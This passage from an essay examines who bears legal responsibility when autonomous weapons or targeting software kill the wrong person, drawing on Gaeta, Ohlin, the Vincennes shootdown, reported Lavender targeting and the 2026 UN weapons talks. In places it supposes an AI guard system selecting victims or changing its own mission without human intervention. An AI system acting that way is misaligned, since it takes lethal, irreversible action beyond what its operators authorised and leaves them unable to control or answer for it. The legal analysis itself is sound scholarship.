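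### Who launches the attack

Most serious crimes require a criminal act as well as a guilty mind. If the computer chose Jones and fired, a defendant might deny having performed the act.

Some writers would welcome that conclusion. Gabriel Hallevy, whom Gaeta discusses, defines a criminal act as an outward physical performance, whether or not anybody willed it. A robot that moves its hydraulic arm therefore performs an act, even if a person is steering it by remote control. The traditional view is that a criminal act must come from a person's will, so a computer's movements don't qualify. On Hallevy's definition, the surge also performs the act of killing, and only the mental part of the crime distinguishes it from Smith.

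Gaeta argues that in war the person who uses the weapon always performs the act. The relevant war crimes are unlawful attacks, such as those on civilians. She separates the act, which is directing or launching an attack, from the circumstances that make it a crime, such as the fact that the victims are civilians. Suppose the commander sends the weapon against an enemy barracks, but a fault sends it to the house of Jones, a civilian, and it kills him. The US Department of Defense calls this an "unintended engagement". On Gaeta's analysis, the commander still launched an attack, just as he would have if a shell had gone astray. The algorithm identified, selected and struck the target, but this explains only why a civilian was hit.

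A commander's guilt depends on his state of mind, and courts differ about what they require. Gaeta reads the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić as requiring that a commander intend the attack but only be reckless about whether the victims were civilians. The rules of the International Criminal Court require intent on both points, so a commander who was only reckless about the victims' status might be guilty in one court but not the other. Gaeta also warns that an "unintended" engagement is not always unintended in the legal sense, because a commander may keep using a weapon that has already struck the wrong people.

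Programmers are harder to hold responsible because they usually work in peacetime, and a war crime has to be connected with a particular armed conflict. Marta Bo argues that programmers could still be responsible if they could foresee the crime, because their control over how the weapon behaves continues while other people use it. A treaty already obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and Gaeta mentions that courts might extend that duty to the individuals who develop it. She says this idea still needs to be explored.

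Gaeta is more confident about holding the state responsible. Bérénice Boutin had argued that when nobody can intervene after a weapon is activated, the link between what a person did and the unlawful strike is too weak for the ordinary rules to attribute the strike to the state. Boutin would instead treat such weapons as acting under the state's direction and control. Gaeta replies that the ordinary rules depend on whether somebody was performing a function of the state, as a soldier who deploys a weapon is, and do not require a causal link. A state therefore cannot avoid responsibility by blaming software that nobody can explain.

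Gaeta's argument works best when someone launches a particular attack at a particular time. It fits less easily when a guard system shoots Jones eight months after a technician switched it on, because it is hard to argue that the technician was launching an attack that whole time. Her argument also identifies who performed the act without guaranteeing that he is guilty. If Jones died in peacetime, none of this law applies, and a prosecutor would use the ordinary law of homicide, as in the case against the Uber car's operator. Gaeta mentions the similar conviction of a Tesla driver who still had a duty to watch the road when his car, with Autopilot on, killed two people near Los Angeles in 2019.

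### Crimes committed through an apparatus

Gaeta calls autonomous weapons tools. If Powers is right, Jones's computer may not be a tool, so it matters whether the commander's guilt depends on the weapon being one. Ohlin (2016) argues in *The Combatant's Stance* that a commander can be guilty of a war crime committed through an autonomous weapon whatever we decide about the weapon's moral status.

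Ohlin finds the legal basis in cases about people. In 1944, soldiers and civilians on the German island of Borkum beat the captured crew of an American bomber during a march that ended with the prisoners' murder. The American prosecutor could not show which defendant had caused which injury. He called them "cogs in the wheel of common design" and argued that the wheel could not have turned without every cog. Adolf Eichmann's trial in Israel was instead about the person who sets such a machine going. The court found that he was not a cog, because he had driven the machinery of the Holocaust.

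Eichmann's case influenced the German legal scholar Claus Roxin. On Roxin's theory, the principal offender is whoever controls the crime, even if someone else carries it out. He extended the theory to people who commit crimes by controlling an organised apparatus of power.

An older rule allowed a court to convict someone of committing a crime through another person only if that other person was innocent, such as a child or someone the accused had deceived. International criminal law has abandoned this rule, so the person used as an instrument can be guilty too. The commander therefore has no defence, whether the computer is only a thing he used to kill Jones or a moral agent through which he killed him.

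Ohlin expects enemy soldiers to treat a sophisticated weapon as having a mind, because to survive they have to work out what it believes and what it is trying to do. He calls this the combatant's stance, and holds that it makes no difference to the commander's liability.

The argument is weakest on control. Eichmann's subordinates did roughly what he wanted, which is why it makes sense to say he controlled the crime. A commander who enters Jones's name controls the killing in much the same way, but the owner of the guard system doesn't, which is Sparrow's complaint. Ohlin recognises this problem when he discusses recklessness. He expects many cases in which a commander recklessly deploys a weapon that then makes an unlawful attack, and he points out that international criminal law has no proper equivalent of manslaughter. A court may have to choose between convicting such a commander as a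 war criminal and acquitting him.

### Selecting and engaging a target

Official definitions of autonomous weapons depend on what the weapon can do without a person, which avoids the question of intention. Under the 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.

Since 2024, a group of government experts has been working on elements for an agreement under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's earlier drafts also used "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes how delegates argued in 2025 about adding "identify". The later draft, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The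 three verbs correspond loosely to the location, target and command representations.

In September 2026, delegates adopted a report containing a definition of autonomous weapons. According to an unofficial, software-generated United Nations transcript of the final session, the chairman said the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. He also said it covers systems that choose targets within a category, as distinct from attacking a specific group that the attackers have picked out themselves. This seems to imply that a weapon sent after Jones by name might fall outside the definition, while one told to shoot armed intruders would fall inside it. If so, the Jones example, in which the computer looks most like a murderer, may not involve an autonomous weapon in the official sense.

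The draft places the duties of the law of war on states, parties to the conflict and individuals, and states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Commanders would have to be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, and a weapon would not be allowed to significantly change the parameters of its own mission without a person's intervention. This last provision would forbid a guard system that comes to choose for itself what kind of victim to attack.

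The September report was weaker in some respects. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Losing the last two would matter most to a judge, because without them there may be no log that shows whether the entry for Jones caused the shot. The International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed stronger rules in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), including a ban on autonomous weapons whose target profile represents a person. That ban would make Jones's computer unlawful however carefully its owners used it.

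Most governments want binding rules. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons*, 2026). But the CCW works by consensus, so one country can stop an agreement. At its November conference in Geneva, members agreed only to spend two more years on a possible accord (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Magnus Løvold writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused the word "negotiate", so the members will "elaborate" an instrument instead. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). At the end of 2026, no treaty deals specifically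 with these weapons, so a court would have to rely on the general law that Gaeta and Ohlin discuss.

### Iran Air Flight 655

People can also make the decision themselves while depending on a computer for almost everything they know about the situation. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the airliner as it climbed out of Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. Crew members mistook it for an F-14 fighter and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship. He authorised the launch of two missiles.

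Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the navy's investigation. The recorded data showed that the airliner had been climbing throughout and sending a civilian identification code. Fogarty's report suggested that stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

The computer's record of the airliner's height and course was largely right, but the crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter, and a person gave the command to fire. Tracing responsibility leads to the officers who misreported the data, to Rogers, and to the designers of the display, which gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling.

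The reuse of track numbers may have been another design problem. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway examined how Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and then gave the old number to a distant American aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who then asked the system about 4474 would have got accurate data about the wrong aircraft. The same thing happens to Jones the baker when the software links his face to the arms dealer's entry.

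In "Preserving a combat commander's moral agency" (2016), Patrick Hew compares the captain's position with Searle's Chinese room. A command system represents an aeroplane full of people as a track number, a speed and a code. If the commander only matches these symbols against rules for opening fire, he is doing the same job as the clerk in Searle's room. Hew argues that a system can undermine a commander's moral agency in this way, or by preventing him from finding out whether its information is true. He connects both with Aristotle's view that compulsion and ignorance can excuse what we do. He concludes that designers should help commanders recover the meaning of the symbols and check their sensors.

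The comparison with Searle's clerk fits Rogers only in part, because the clerk has no idea that he is shooting at anyone, whereas Rogers knew that he was shooting down an aircraft and what that would do to the people in it. He was more like Smith striking a man in the dark. Hew's point about checking is more convincing, since Rogers had only a few minutes and had to rely on what his officers told him. When that point excuses a commander, it does so by giving the judge reason to look at whoever designed and bought the system.

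Fogarty recommended censuring one officer, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure, and nobody was punished. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability. A state can compensate people even when no individual seems guilty enough to punish. Compensation fills part of the responsibility gap that worries Sparrow, though perhaps not the part the families cared about most.

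### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described two Israeli targeting programs in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. These sources said that one program, Lavender, rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. The other, "Where's Daddy?", tracked these suspects and sent an alert when they entered their family homes, and officers then approved strikes.

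One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Yet according to the report, the officers knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Sources also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander.

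The army denied using an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules but said it had acted lawfully. The report supports what Abraham's sources said about civilian deaths, but doesn't confirm their claims about 20-second reviews or a 10% error rate.

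According to Abraham, one program supplied the target representation, another supplied the location, and people gave the command. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) distinguishes these programs from autonomous weapons because they support decisions about targets but do not carry out attacks. The UN definition would not cover them. But an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name could approve 180 names an hour, and would have little chance of discovering that one belonged to a baker.

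Gaeta reports Boutin's suggestion that when an operator can hardly decide against a system's recommendation, we should look to those in the chain of command who chose to use the system and could judge how much control the operator needed. If the reports are accurate, the people to question would include whoever decided what rating was high enough, whoever accepted the error rate and whoever decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable. The approving officer would still be among them. If he knew that one name in ten was wrong, he can't plead ignorance of the risk, though under the rules of the International Criminal Court recklessness might not be enough to convict him of attacking civilians.

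The error rate also covers only the people whom the system mistook for militants. It excludes the families in the houses, though officers expected some of them to die. Whether that was lawful depends on a human judgement about how many deaths an attack justified.

### Whether the computer's intention reduces anyone's share

A finding that the computer intended to kill Jones would not by itself make the commander less responsible. His lawyer will say that it does, and the experiments on blame suggest that some jurors would agree, but this argument assumes that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to share out. If Smith hires a gunman to kill Jones, both are fully guilty of murder. In 2011, Keith Miller and a group of other computer ethicists adopted the same principle for software. Under their rules, one person's responsibility for a computing artifact does not shrink simply because more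 people become involved.

The lawyer has a better argument from causation. Courts sometimes hold that someone else's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal chain between a defendant's act and a death. If Smith leaves a loaded gun on a table and a stranger uses it to murder Jones, Smith may have been careless, but many courts would say he did not kill Jones. Perhaps the computer's decision breaks the chain in the same way.

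This doesn't excuse the commander who typed Jones's name, because a person who sets out to have someone killed can't escape blame by pointing to the killer's free choice. It would also require the computer to have much more than an intention. The stranger understood what he was doing and could have refrained because it was wrong. A two-year-old who picked up the gun might intend to pull the trigger, but we would blame Smith even more.

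For the guard system, the judge can compare a version of the case in which the system's states amount to a real intention to kill Jones with one in which a sceptic is right that those states mean nothing to the system. Everything else is the same, including what the company knew, what it tested and how easily it could have kept the weapon unloaded. It is hard to see why the company should deserve less blame in one version than in the other. The company does deserve less blame than the commander, but that is because it didn't want Jones dead.

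A machine's intentions could affect who is responsible by changing what people may reasonably rely on. A company that hires a trained human guard can leave a good deal to his judgement, partly because he can see that he shouldn't shoot a visitor. If a machine had that ability, and the company had good evidence of it, the company might have a similar excuse. The company has no such excuse if the machine forms aims but can't question them. Such a machine needs closer supervision than a simple tool, and a company that knew this and still left it alone with a loaded weapon would bear more responsibility.
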